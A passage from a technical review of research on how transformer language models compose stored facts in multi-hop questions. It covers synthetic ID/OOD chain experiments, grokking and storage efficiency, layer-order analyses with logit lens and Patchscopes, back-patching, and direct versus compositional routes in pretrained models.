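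Wang and colleagues inferred the second copy from the circuit rather than finding it in the weights. The bridge might also reach the upper layers in a form that the second lookup cannot use. Zhang and Chen (2026) found evidence of this problem in models that reuse the same layers, in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. But this mismatch is unlikely to be the whole explanation here. Wang and colleagues split the facts rather than the entities, so Michelle is also the bridge in many ID chains, and the upper layers can use her state to retrieve other facts about her.

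### Which hop the model must have practised

If the model lacks only the second copy, it should be able to use an OOD fact as the first hop. Ye and colleagues tested this with chains that mix the two kinds of fact:

| First fact | Second fact | New chains after long training |
|---|---|---|
| ID | ID | nearly all correct |
| OOD | ID | many correct, but only late in training |
| ID | OOD | almost none correct |
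| OOD | OOD | almost none correct |

In the replication by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy on chains with an OOD first fact and an ID second fact exceeded 80%.

To test the role of the second hop, Ye and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they removed every training chain that used certain ID facts as the second hop. The model still saw these facts as first hops, and in one version also as single facts. It failed on new chains that ended in one of them, but its accuracy on other chains did not change. Midway through learning, it also did better on facts that had been the second hop in more training chains.

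Ye and colleagues found that a model trained only on chains of ID facts still learned to answer new combinations of them, though later than a model also trained on the single facts. This fits the idea that the second lookup has its own store of facts, which the model fills as it trains on chains.

The late success with OOD first facts has a different cause. The first lookup in a chain is the same as the lookup for a single fact, so the model can find the bridge as soon as it knows the fact. But the upper layers have learned to work with bridge states that come from ID facts. Ye and colleagues measured how similar the states for the same bridge were. The states from ID facts first became more alike, and those from OOD facts later moved towards them as accuracy rose on chains with an OOD first fact. This happened when 80% of the facts were ID, but not at 50% or 30%. Being able to decode the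 bridge was not enough, since in one test the model could do so from OOD facts in 98.6% of cases while still failing on these chains.

The pattern extends to three hops. With 1,000 entities and 120,000 three-hop training chains, the model learned to answer new chains of ID facts. Among chains that included an OOD fact, the model improved significantly only on those where the OOD fact came first. The model seems to need separate training for each later hop.

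The failure also appears in natural language. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained GPT-2 models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, they tried nine kinds of additional training text, eight of which included two-hop statements. The remaining people appeared only in single facts. With those eight kinds of text, the model correctly answered up to 89% of single-fact questions about the remaining people, but at most 2% of two-hop questions. In the baseline tests, models with up to 774 million parameters did no better than smaller ones.

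GPT-2 reached 76% accuracy for the people who did appear in two-hop statements. Statements that named the bridge left accuracy at 2% on their own, while those that omitted it raised accuracy to between 54% and 71%. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the higher scores reflect associations the model had learned for particular people rather than a reusable procedure for chaining facts.

### Supplying the missing facts

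Zhang and colleagues tried to repair a trained model by teaching the missing facts directly to its upper layers. For a fact such as (Michelle, birth year, 1964), they took the layer 5 states that represent "Michelle" and "birth year" from training chains, fed them into layer 6, and trained layers 6 to 8 to output 1964. The extra examples contained only single facts. After fewer than 8,000 additional steps, accuracy had risen substantially on the chains that end in OOD facts, where 3.5 million steps of ordinary training had barely helped.

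This is strong evidence that the lower layers already handled their share of the retrieval and that the upper layers lacked something that training on single facts can supply. Zhang and colleagues, who describe this gap a little differently from Wang and colleagues, think the upper layers have learned to convert a finished answer into output but not to reason from a bridge. For OOD facts, the two descriptions predict much the same behaviour, because a lookup in the upper layers needs both a procedure and the fact.

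A change to the training data can have a similar effect. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the ordinary eight-layer design but showed every atomic fact in a second format as well:

```
Chain:             h       r1   r2   →   t
Ordinary fact:     b       r2        →   t
Shifted fact:      blank   b    r2   →   t
```

The blank is a meaningless placeholder token. It moves r2 to the third position, where r2 would be in a chain, and puts the bridge in the second position, where the model would have worked it out. In a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations, the model eventually answered all OOD chains correctly, although no OOD fact had appeared in a training chain.

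Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of this training data. When only the OOD facts appeared in the shifted format, the model failed on OOD chains. When all the ID facts but only some of the OOD facts appeared in that format, it succeeded on some OOD chains. Without two-hop examples, it failed on ID chains too. They argue that because the ID facts appear both in chains and in the shifted format, the model handles a shifted fact in the same way as a second hop.

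This result qualifies Ye and colleagues' finding. A fact may not need to appear in an actual chain, as long as the model is trained on it in a form that it processes like a second hop. It is less clear how far this extends, because in the world with 2,000 entities, OOD accuracy rose much more slowly and was still incomplete when training ended. Venuto and Venuto measured only accuracy, so their results cannot show whether the shifted format created a second copy of the fact in the upper layers.

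### Why the model stops memorizing

Memorizing and chaining both fit the training data, but they require different amounts of storage. Wang and colleagues used the number of stored facts as a rough measure of a circuit's complexity. In the main run, the count is:

```
Memorizing:   40,000 atomic facts + 273,600 chain answers      = 313,600
Chaining:     40,000 in lower layers + at most 40,000 in upper ≤  80,000
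```

The true maximum for chaining is 78,000, because the 2,000 OOD facts are never the second hop in training. Although chaining needs only about a quarter of the storage that memorization does, the model memorizes first because it can learn each answer separately. The chaining circuit then gradually replaces the memorized answers.

Weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, partly drives the switch. Weights that don't help reduce the error fade, so training favours a circuit that can fit the same data with smaller weights. Grokking came sooner when Wang and colleagues increased weight decay and later when they reduced it. The optimization method may also favour simpler solutions.

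For the same reason, the model never copies the OOD facts into its upper layers. Copying them would mean storing 2,000 more facts without reducing the training error. The training that makes the model generalize to new ID chains therefore does not prepare it for OOD chains.

The saving in storage is even larger for comparisons. The comparison experiment had 20,000 atomic facts and about 130,000 training comparisons, so memorizing everything would mean storing about 150,000 items. The parallel circuit needs only one copy of each fact, or 20,000 in total. It also uses that copy for the OOD facts, so in this case the circuit that stores the least also generalizes fully.

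The more inferred facts there are per atomic fact, the more storage a model can save by chaining atomic facts instead of memorizing the inferred ones. If φ is the number of training chains per ID fact, memorizing requires 40,000 + 38,000φ stored items, while chaining never requires more than 80,000. The two are about equal when φ is 1, and memorizing requires more as φ grows. As this predicts, models learned to generalize faster at higher values of φ. When φ was 18, accuracy on new ID chains reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data. However, that training set contained about 95% of all possible ID chains.

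Zhang and Chen used a low ratio of two chains per fact. Their two separate worlds had 5,000 facts each, and they trained on 10,000 chains from the first. By the same count, memorizing needs 20,000 stored items and chaining up to 15,000, so chaining saves little storage. Their standard eight-layer transformer never answered more than 1.2% of chains from the second world correctly. It also stayed below 32% on new chains from the first, so it had not learned to chain reliably even there. Its failure on the second world is therefore weaker evidence for the missing copy than the failure of a model that has mastered ID chains.

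Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed the efficiency explanation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* and tested it on one-layer transformers. They found that memorizing became less efficient as the training set grew, while the efficiency of the generalizing circuit did not change. They also confirmed the surprising prediction that a network that has already generalized can go back to memorizing if it continues training on too little data. These results suggest that there is a critical amount of data above which generalizing is more efficient than memorizing.

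Wang and colleagues found no such effect from the amount of data. When they changed the number of entities but kept the ratio at 9, generalization lagged behind training by about the same number of passes through the data. The two results are compatible because, although a rule takes up the same space however many examples illustrate it, a larger world also has more facts to store. Doubling the number of entities doubles the number of facts stored by both circuits, so their relative efficiency stays the same.

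### Measuring how many copies a model stores

In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested the idea of duplicate storage without relying on a circuit. The EleutherAI study starts from Allen-Zhu and Li's result that a well-trained transformer can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If two-hop questions require each fact to be stored twice, a model of a given size should be able to handle only about half as many facts.

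They compared three ways to answer a question such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?":

| Method | Storage needed | New chains it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize each two-hop answer | every answer separately | none |
| Use separate first and second lookups, f2(f1(Bob, mother), boss) | each fact twice | those whose facts it has practised in the same positions |
| Apply one lookup twice, f(f(Bob, mother), boss) | each fact once | all whose facts it knows |

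In the dataset, each person has 17 relations to other people and four further properties, such as a birth city. With 100,000 people, specifying one takes about 17 bits. One person's relations therefore take up about 280 bits if the model stores them once and 560 bits if it stores them twice. Memorizing all the two-hop answers that name a person would take about 4,800 bits for each person in the dataset.

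Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, on worlds of 1,000 to 250,000 people. From each model's errors, they calculated how much information it must have stored under each of the three methods, and compared this with the known capacity. The method with two separate lookups fitted best by far. When the models wrote out the intermediate person's name before answering, the measurements fitted a single copy of each fact, which makes sense because the written name lets the model run the same lookup again from layer 1.

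The support is indirect. Models trained on single facts in this set-up stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter, and results for the two-hop models did not follow a straight line as model size increased. Results for 12-layer models were less consistent than for the main 4-layer ones. The method tests two assumptions at once, the capacity limit and how the model answers, and Johnston and colleagues do not consider the fit conclusive.

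Their tests of generalization are consistent with this. They kept certain people, relations or facts out of one position in every training chain, but still included every fact as a single question. The models could answer new combinations of facts if each part had appeared in the same position in the training chains, but failed if any part had not. Unlike Ye and colleagues, they found no generalization even to first hops that were missing from the training chains. This may be because their models were much smaller and close to their storage limit.

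Johnston and colleagues found no support for the separate lookups when they trained probes to find the bridge in the hidden states. The bridge was hardly easier to recover than any other relation of the first person, and no easier in models that generalized than in models that had only memorized. Here, storage measurements and behaviour showed a difference that the probes did not.

A further experiment shows that models do not always learn the more efficient circuit. With four relations per person instead of 17, some small models memorized two-hop answers and never began to generalize, although chaining would have let them answer more questions correctly. Johnston and colleagues' explanation is that these models got stuck memorizing. The training data contained ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question, so memorizing two-hop answers reduced the error fastest at first and filled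 the available storage. Learning the single facts that chaining requires would have meant losing some memorized answers, which would have temporarily increased the error.

### The odds of finding facts in the right order

Suppose a model stored each fact only once, in a layer chosen at random and independently of the others. A chain of two facts would work only if the second fact were in a later layer than the first, which would happen about half the time. For a chain of k facts, only one of the k! possible orders works, so the probability is about 1/k!.

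This formula ignores cases where two facts share a layer and cannot follow each other. With L layers, the exact probability is the number of ways to choose k different layers, divided by the number of all possible placements:

P = C(L, k) / L^k

| Facts in the chain | 8 layers | 32 layers | Limit, 1/k! |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.8% | 48.4% | 50% |
| 3 | 10.9% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 3.4% | 4.2% |

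Parallel retrieval does not depend on the order in which the facts are retrieved. To compare the birth years of A and B, for example, the model can retrieve either one in layer 3 and the other in layer 6, provided that enough layers remain after both for the comparison.

Better placement could improve the odds for some chains, but only by worsening them for others. "Barack's wife's husband" requires the fact about Michelle's husband to be above the fact about Barack's wife, while "Michelle's husband's wife" requires the opposite order. With one copy of each fact, the model can answer at most one of these questions by chaining. A second copy of each makes failure much less likely. If each fact sits in two random layers, a two-hop chain fails only when both copies of the second fact are below both copies of the first, which happens one time in six, ignoring ties.

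The count depends on the strong assumptions that a lookup happens in a single layer, that it works equally well for a named entity and for a bridge, and that facts are spread evenly through the stack. In pretrained models, a lookup takes several layers, and most facts about a named subject become available early. If every fact were stored only in the same few early layers, the odds for a chain would be far below one half. But training can create additional copies of facts in the layers where chains need them, as it does for ID facts in the composition experiment.

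GPT-J, a pretrained model with 28 layers, shows signs of such copies. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit to the model's early layers that changed the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answered "Hartford" when the question named Spain, but still answered "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship.

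## Sequential retrieval in pretrained language models

Small models trained on invented facts carry out the second lookup of a chain in higher layers than the first. Language models trained on ordinary text often do the same, although the evidence is less clean. The first detailed studies, from 2024, used older models such as LLaMA 2 and Pythia. Later work has found signs of the same order in newer ones.

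### Scoring the two hops separately

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested each hop on its own. They wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts covering 52 types of chain and ran them on LLaMA 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and used the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" as a recall score. They then changed the prompt so that it no longer referred to him, by naming another song ("Thriller") or another relation ("a plagiarist of"). If the model identifies the singer, the original prompt should score higher than the altered one more than half the time, the rate expected by chance. At the best layer, the original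 prompt scored higher in 71% of cases for the 7B model when the song changed and in 63% when the relation changed. For the 70B model, the figures were 78% and 76%.

For the second hop, they tested whether the model uses the bridge. They compared its output for the two-hop prompt with its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is":

consistency = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2)

Here p2 and p1 are the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens after the two-hop and the one-hop prompt, and H is the cross-entropy between them. Yang and colleagues shifted the hidden state in the direction that most increases the recall score and checked whether consistency rose too. At the best layer, it did in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases for the three model sizes, against 50% by chance, so larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second. In the 7B model, both tests succeeded together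 in at most 46% of cases, against 25% by chance. A few types of chain did much better, such as prompts about the founder of a person's university, which passed the second-hop test more than 80% of the time in all three models.

The second hop may look weaker partly because its test is harder to pass. The first test compares two different prompts, while the second makes a tiny change to one state in one layer, and the model may also carry the bridge elsewhere. Yang and colleagues therefore regard their results as a possible lower bound. The first-hop score, however, may be too high, because the 71% comes from the last layer of the 7B model. There, the lens only gives the probability that "Stevie" is the next word, and no later layer remains to look up his mother.

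### When the bridge and the answer appear

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) compared chains that a model completes with chains that it fails to complete. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, in the query "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

To exclude shortcuts, they dropped a query if the model could answer it with part of the chain missing. If "The spouse of the performer is" already yields Yoko Ono, the model may be guessing a famous name. If "The spouse of Imagine is" yields her, the model may associate her with the song without identifying its performer. Between 70,334 and 74,056 queries remained for each model. These filters would not catch a model that had memorized the answer to the whole phrase.

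Biran and colleagues then drew two sets of queries for each of six models. In the success set, the model answers both the full query and its first hop correctly. In the failure set, it answers each hop correctly when asked separately but gets the full query wrong. The sets contain between 172 and 656 queries.

They applied Patchscopes to the states from every layer, looking for the bridge at the last token of "Imagine" and the answer at the final "is". The table gives the average layer at which each first became decodable.

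| Model | Layers | Bridge, successes | Bridge, failures | Answer, successes | Answer, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

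In every model, the bridge appears before the answer on average. In between, information has to move from "Imagine" to the end of the prompt. Biran and colleagues detected this movement in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers, by blocking attention between the two positions or finding the bridge at the end of the prompt. When the models answered correctly, MLP sublayers made the predicted word the top-ranked token more often than attention sublayers did. This fits a second lookup in the upper layers, although the MLPs could instead be strengthening an answer the model has already found.

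The paper's title refers to the idea that a model fails when it finds the bridge too late. The clearest support comes from LLaMA 3 8B, where the bridge appeared at layer 8.9 in successes and 11.9 in failures. If the layers that can look up Lennon's spouse end soon after that point, a three-layer delay could cause the failure. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures, and in LLaMA 2 7B the gap was only 0.2 layers.

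The averages also leave out many queries, because Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge at "Imagine" in only 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and the set. Patchscopes can add information, so its estimate of the layer where an entity appears may be too early.

### Back-patching

If the upper layers lack a fact that the lower ones store, returning the intermediate result to the lower layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. For the query about "Imagine", it could work as follows:

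1. Run the model on the query and record the hidden state at one token after a later layer, such as layer 15.
2. Run the same query again, and after an earlier layer, such as layer 5, replace the state at the same token with the recorded one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the answer.

The recorded state goes through layers 6 to 15 a second time. If it already represents Lennon, those layers can retrieve facts about him, as they would if the question had named him. The method adds no weights and doesn't require knowing who the bridge is.

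Biran and colleagues applied back-patching either at the end of "Imagine" or at the last token of the prompt. At "Imagine", it repaired between 32% of failures (LLaMA 2 13B) and 66% (Pythia 6.9B). At the last token, it repaired between 36% and 62%, depending on the model. In LLaMA 3 8B, it repaired 39% of failures at "Imagine" and 47% at the last token.

These figures are upper bounds on what the method could achieve in use. Biran and colleagues counted a query as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, so they chose the best pair after seeing the results. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed for 39% of queries. Neighbouring pairs give similar results, so luck probably contributes less than this, but measuring its contribution requires a control. The method also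 "kept" 100% of the correct answers because the same rule required only one pair to leave the answer intact.

In *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, Serval (2026) compared back-patching with a control that inserts a state from a different prompt. The gains were small and unstable, and Serval concluded that back-patching is not a reliable signal of where the second hop happens. The experiments used weekday arithmetic, on which SmolLM3 answered 96% of one-step questions and 36% of two-step questions correctly. They don't rule out a real effect on stored facts, but they show that a repair alone is weak evidence for a missing fact.

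Back-patching may repair the first hop instead of the second. *Layer-Order Inversion* proposes that it compensates for weak recall in the early layers. The results of Biran and colleagues are compatible with this. In LLaMA 2 13B, repairs at "Imagine" mostly used states from the lower layers, where the model is still identifying the performer, so a second pass could help it find Lennon. Repairs at the last token mostly moved states from upper layers to lower ones, which better fits the explanation of a missing second copy.

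Some failures may come from competition between the bridge and the answer. According to *Back Attention* (2025), which studied Llama models, the upper layers at the position of the first relation strengthen the bridge as a possible output. When this information reaches the last position, the model can output Lennon instead of Ono. In the failures that the paper analyses, features of the bridge arrive at layer 28 and can activate only the knowledge in layers 28 to 31, although the relevant knowledge is spread over layers 20 to 31. Late arrival would therefore be harmful even if the upper layers store the needed fact, because part of the lookup would already have run without the bridge.

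Using back-patching in practice would require choosing the layers before knowing the answer. *Auto-Patching* (2025) trained a classifier to decide when to patch states in LLaMA 2 and reports better results on two-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset. Biran and colleagues expect that a written chain of thought would work far better if accuracy is the only aim.

### The same order in newer models

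In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, retrieves facts in the same sequence that researchers had already traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku represented Texas internally before answering "Austin". Replacing its internal representation of Texas with one of California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

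A Jacobian lens interprets a hidden state using the average effect, across many texts, of small changes at that layer on the model's output. It often finds information in earlier layers than the logit lens does. At the city's name, the US state first appeared among the Jacobian lens's top five words at a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. At the last token, the state appeared before the capital in 92% of the US questions that the model answered correctly. The median layer was 23 for the state and 27 for the capital.

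To test whether the model used the state, they removed the part of the vector at "Dallas" that represents Texas and added the corresponding part for California. Across 40 pairs of US questions, this kind of swap produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, while random changes of the same kind never did. Swapping the state at the last token produced the new capital in at most 8% of pairs, even though the state was also readable there. The model apparently uses the copy of the state at the city's position.

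English word order may explain this difference from the synthetic chains. In the synthetic chains, the second relation comes last, so the second lookup has to happen at the final position. In the Dallas prompt, "capital" comes before "Dallas", so the city's position has access to everything in the question. The second lookup could begin there, in a later layer than the first.

For cities outside the United States, swapping the country at the city's position changed the answer as intended in 98% of pairs, so the model depended on the country. Yet the capital was usually readable at the last token no later than the country, which would fit a memorized link from city to capital. The order in which a lens detects two entities can therefore mislead readers about how the model uses them.

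Zahedi and colleagues tested only questions that Gemma answered correctly, 25 of 46 for the US and 30 of 51 for other countries. When Gemma was wrong, it usually gave the intermediate answer, such as "Florida" for a question about Tampa. These errors look more like a missing or late second hop than a failure to identify the bridge.

A larger set of chains about US capitals gave a similar result. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) maps the internal features that contribute to an output and uses a language model to group and label them. The method found features for the intermediate state in 97 of 100 prompts. Suppressing these features lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling their strength raised it, including on prompts the model had answered wrongly.

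The layer at which the bridge entity becomes available also matters in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) replaced the state at the end of a description, such as "the performer of Imagine", with the model's state for the entity itself. This helped with the second hop in early to middle layers but not in late ones. A separate test blocked later positions from attending to the bridge from a chosen layer through the top layer. Blocking from an early layer removed 40% to 48% of correct answers. Blocking from layer 18 in Llama, 24 in Qwen2.5 and 26 in Qwen3 left at least 90% of them intact, so by then the models had mostly finished reading the bridge.

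Measurements of overall depth use do not show a similar pattern. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 and found no evidence that the models use more depth to combine intermediate results when questions have more hops. They also found that skipping layers in the second half of the stack affected predictions much less than skipping earlier layers. As *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out, the 2025 paper's scores are averages over all tokens of the generated answer. Such an average could hide a late lookup that matters for only one token. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model with enough layers uses a further block of them for every hop.

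### New facts in early and late layers

Back-patching gives only indirect evidence of what the upper layers store. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested storage more directly by teaching a pretrained model new facts and controlling which layers could change. They used OLMo 7B, an open model with 32 layers, and two small sets of facts that pair 20 invented people with 20 real cities:

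| | New first hop | New second hop |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in training | John Doe lives in Tokyo | The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe |
| Fact the model already has | People in Tokyo speak Japanese | Sensō-ji temple is in Tokyo |
| Inference to test | Language spoken in John Doe's city | Mayor of the city with Sensō-ji temple |

Feng and colleagues trained the model only on the new facts, eight times each, and not on the inferences. They then ranked the 20 possible answers by the probability the model gave them. A rank of 0 means the right answer came first, and guessing gives an average rank of 9.5.

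| Layers allowed to change | First-hop fact | First-hop inference | Second-hop fact | Second-hop inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 only | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Last 8 only | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| None | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 9.5 |

Either group of layers could learn the facts perfectly, but what the model could infer from them depended on which group had learned them. When the first 24 layers learned "John Doe lives in Tokyo", the later layers could then retrieve the language. When only the last eight layers learned it, the city became available too late for this second step. The fact about the mayor was useful as a second hop only when the last layers had learned it. Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts this pattern, which here appears in a model pretrained on ordinary text.

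Feng and colleagues also trained all layers, then restored some to their original weights. Restoring the last eight layers left first-hop inferences at rank 0.0 but worsened second-hop inferences from 1.8 to 6.3. Restoring the first 24 worsened first-hop inferences from 0.0 to 8.4 and barely affected second-hop ones. Ordinary training had therefore stored usable information in both groups of layers, even though no training example combined facts.

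In the synthetic experiments, facts learned alone never became usable as second hops. OLMo probably differed because it had already learned during pretraining how to use facts in its later layers. The measures also differ, since ranking the right answer near the top of 20 options is much easier than producing it from a vocabulary of thousands of entities. Even on the easier measure, the second-hop inferences did not reach rank 0 when all layers were trained.

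Feng and colleagues distinguish the components that store a new fact from the "extractive structures" around them. Upstream components turn the question into a query for the stored fact, and downstream components use the result. The researchers estimated each component's role from how its weights or output affected the probability of the right answer. When the new fact was the first hop, it was stored mainly in early and middle MLPs at the person's name, and the downstream components were in late layers at the end of the prompt. When it was the second hop, the upstream components were early and middle MLPs at the landmark's name, and the fact was stored mainly in late MLPs at the last token, with some of it in late attention heads.

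They suggest that a model learns these structures when it encounters the consequences of a fact it already has, because retrieving the fact then helps it predict the text. To test this, they invented a relation between people and cities and assigned each city a random animal, so that a person's city determined their animal. They trained the model on 80 people, presenting the cities first, the animals first, or both mixed together. The model then learned the cities of 20 new people, and they tested whether it could infer those people's animals. It did much better after cities-first or mixed training than after animals-first training. The new facts were always first hops, and the model had already practised the second hop, from city to animal, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn to use an unpractised second hop in the same way.

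Another test separated this link between cities and animals from the facts about particular people. Feng and colleagues calculated how the weights changed when the model learned the animals after the cities, then added that change to another copy trained with the cities shuffled among the people. The average rank of the animal that matched each person's new city improved from 9.1 to 1.1. Adding the change from training on the animals alone gave an average rank of 8.4. With the change from learning the animals after the cities, the model could evidently find the animal for whatever city it retrieved. That change also included some memorized pairs of people and animals, since the original animals also moved up the ranking.

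The results depend on the training settings. At a learning rate about three times higher, OLMo still learned the facts but was much worse at drawing inferences from them. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the same effects, but more weakly. All three did worse when the new fact was the second hop.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* uses a different method and also supports the idea of two storage sites. The method inserts selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original model while it processes particular tokens. The model could retrieve newly learned facts either while processing an entity's name or at the last token before the answer. In some cases one route was enough, and in others retrieval required both.

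## Parallel and direct routes in pretrained language models

A pretrained model can answer some multi-step questions directly, without retrieving each fact in turn. For example, if its training text often mentioned "Imagine" alongside Yoko Ono, it may be able to name her as the wife of the song's performer without first identifying John Lennon. This direct route involves no second lookup, so the order of the layers does not limit it. But it works only for combinations the model has already learned to associate, while a chain of lookups can join facts that never appeared together. Researchers have found signs of both routes in pretrained models, sometimes for the same answer.

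### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Layer-Order Inversion*, 2026) tested whether models resolve the hops of longer chains in order. They ran GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of two- to four-hop questions with a known answer for every hop. For each model, they kept only the questions where it got both the full chain and each single hop right. This left 275 four-hop questions for Llama but only 42 for GPT-J.

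They used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which each entity became readable. If the model works through the hops in order, the first bridge should appear at the subject's last token before the final answer appears at the last token of the question. The averages were:

| Hops | Llama 3 8B, first bridge | Llama 3 8B, answer | GPT-J, first bridge | GPT-J, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
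| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

Layer-order inversion is the paper's term for cases where a later entity becomes readable before a bridge it should depend on. In these averages, the answer precedes the first bridge only in Llama's four-hop questions, but individual questions show the effect more often. In Llama, the answer preceded the first bridge in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. These percentages cover only the questions where Patchscopes found both entities, between 116 and 258 for each number of hops.

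Liu and colleagues explain the inversion as broad early recall followed by selective extraction. They argue that the early MLP layers bring up many entities related to the text so far, including some that belong to later hops. The last token can draw on the whole question, so the answer may surface there before every bridge has surfaced. Attention in the upper layers then extracts what is relevant to the answer. They describe the output as a sum over possible paths:

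P(answer) = Σ P(path) × P(answer | path)

One path goes through each hop in turn, and another leads directly from the question to the answer. On this view, the chains that earlier studies found are the most probable path but not the only one. The direct path would explain why models sometimes answer a multi-hop question correctly even though they fail when asked for one of its facts separately. But the researchers do not estimate how probable each path is, so the formula cannot predict when a model will rely on each.

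Some of the early readings are probably noise. The Patchscopes prompt already describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. If the inserted state carries little information, the model may write the name of a common country or city, which can match the right answer by chance. Recording the earliest layer where the answer appears makes this worse, because a single chance match in a low layer determines the result. On three-hop questions, for example, the final answer appeared at Llama's subject token at layer 2.6 on average, before the subject's own name at layer 5.3. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs that were least similar to the question. On four-hop questions, Llama's final answer still appeared first, but its lead shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on how they applied the filter.

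An answer that can be read from early layers may have no effect on the output. Researchers tested this by running each question normally but replacing one activation with its value from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early activations at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing them at the subject did, especially for longer chains. In Llama, replacing them at the last few tokens had much less effect than replacing them at the subject. The early activations at the end of the question therefore matter less in Llama, the model with the clearest inversion. Even in GPT-J, the test can't show that an early version of the answer causes the effect, because the same activations could be carrying the subject or a bridge entity to later layers.

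Early answers may also come from memorized associations. Requiring the model to know each fact in the chain doesn't rule this out, because the model could still answer from an association. Biran and colleagues' filter, which drops questions the model can answer with part of the chain missing, would be a more direct check.

A model may still use the bridge even when the answer becomes readable early. In the non-US questions of Zahedi and colleagues, Gemma's answer depended on the country, even though the capital was usually readable no later than the country. Inversion is therefore a good reason not to infer a chain from the order of the readings, but it is weak evidence that there is no chain.

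### When the bridge leaves no trace

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that some two-step tasks leave a clear trace of the intermediate result and others leave none, even when the model answers correctly. They studied 18 tasks, mainly in a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters. Each prompt gives ten input-output pairs and then a new input, without naming the steps. One task is to find the opposite of an English word and translate it into Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico".

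Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to see how highly each layer ranked the intermediate result. When the task was to give the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, the English antonym was clearly readable at earlier layers than the translation. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director was not readable at any layer. They call processing compositional if it computes the intermediate result and direct if it shows no sign of doing so.

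Most correct answers showed a clear pattern. In 82% of them, the intermediate result either reached the top two tokens at some layer or never entered the top ten. Adding 10 to a number and doubling it left a different trace of the intermediate result than adding 100 and doubling it, even though the two tasks have the same structure. Accuracy was a weak predictor of the route, explaining only 22% of the variation between tasks.

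A better predictor was how simply the input and the answer were related in the model's vocabulary. A transformer has a vector for each token it reads and another for each token it can write. For each task, the researchers looked for a single shift t that leads from one to the other:

input vector + t ≈ output vector of the answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted the shift t on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better the shift worked, the less readable the intermediate result was. Across the 12 tasks with enough correct answers, how well it worked explained 65% of the variation in readability, and the average over five models was 66%. They suggest that a model treats a well-represented mapping as a single step and otherwise composes two steps.

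This is a correlation over a dozen tasks, and its strength depends on the method. With a version of Patchscopes in place of the logit lens, the fit explained only 30% of the variation. A single shift may also work better when all the answers resemble each other, as birth years do, so the measure could partly reflect the type of answer.

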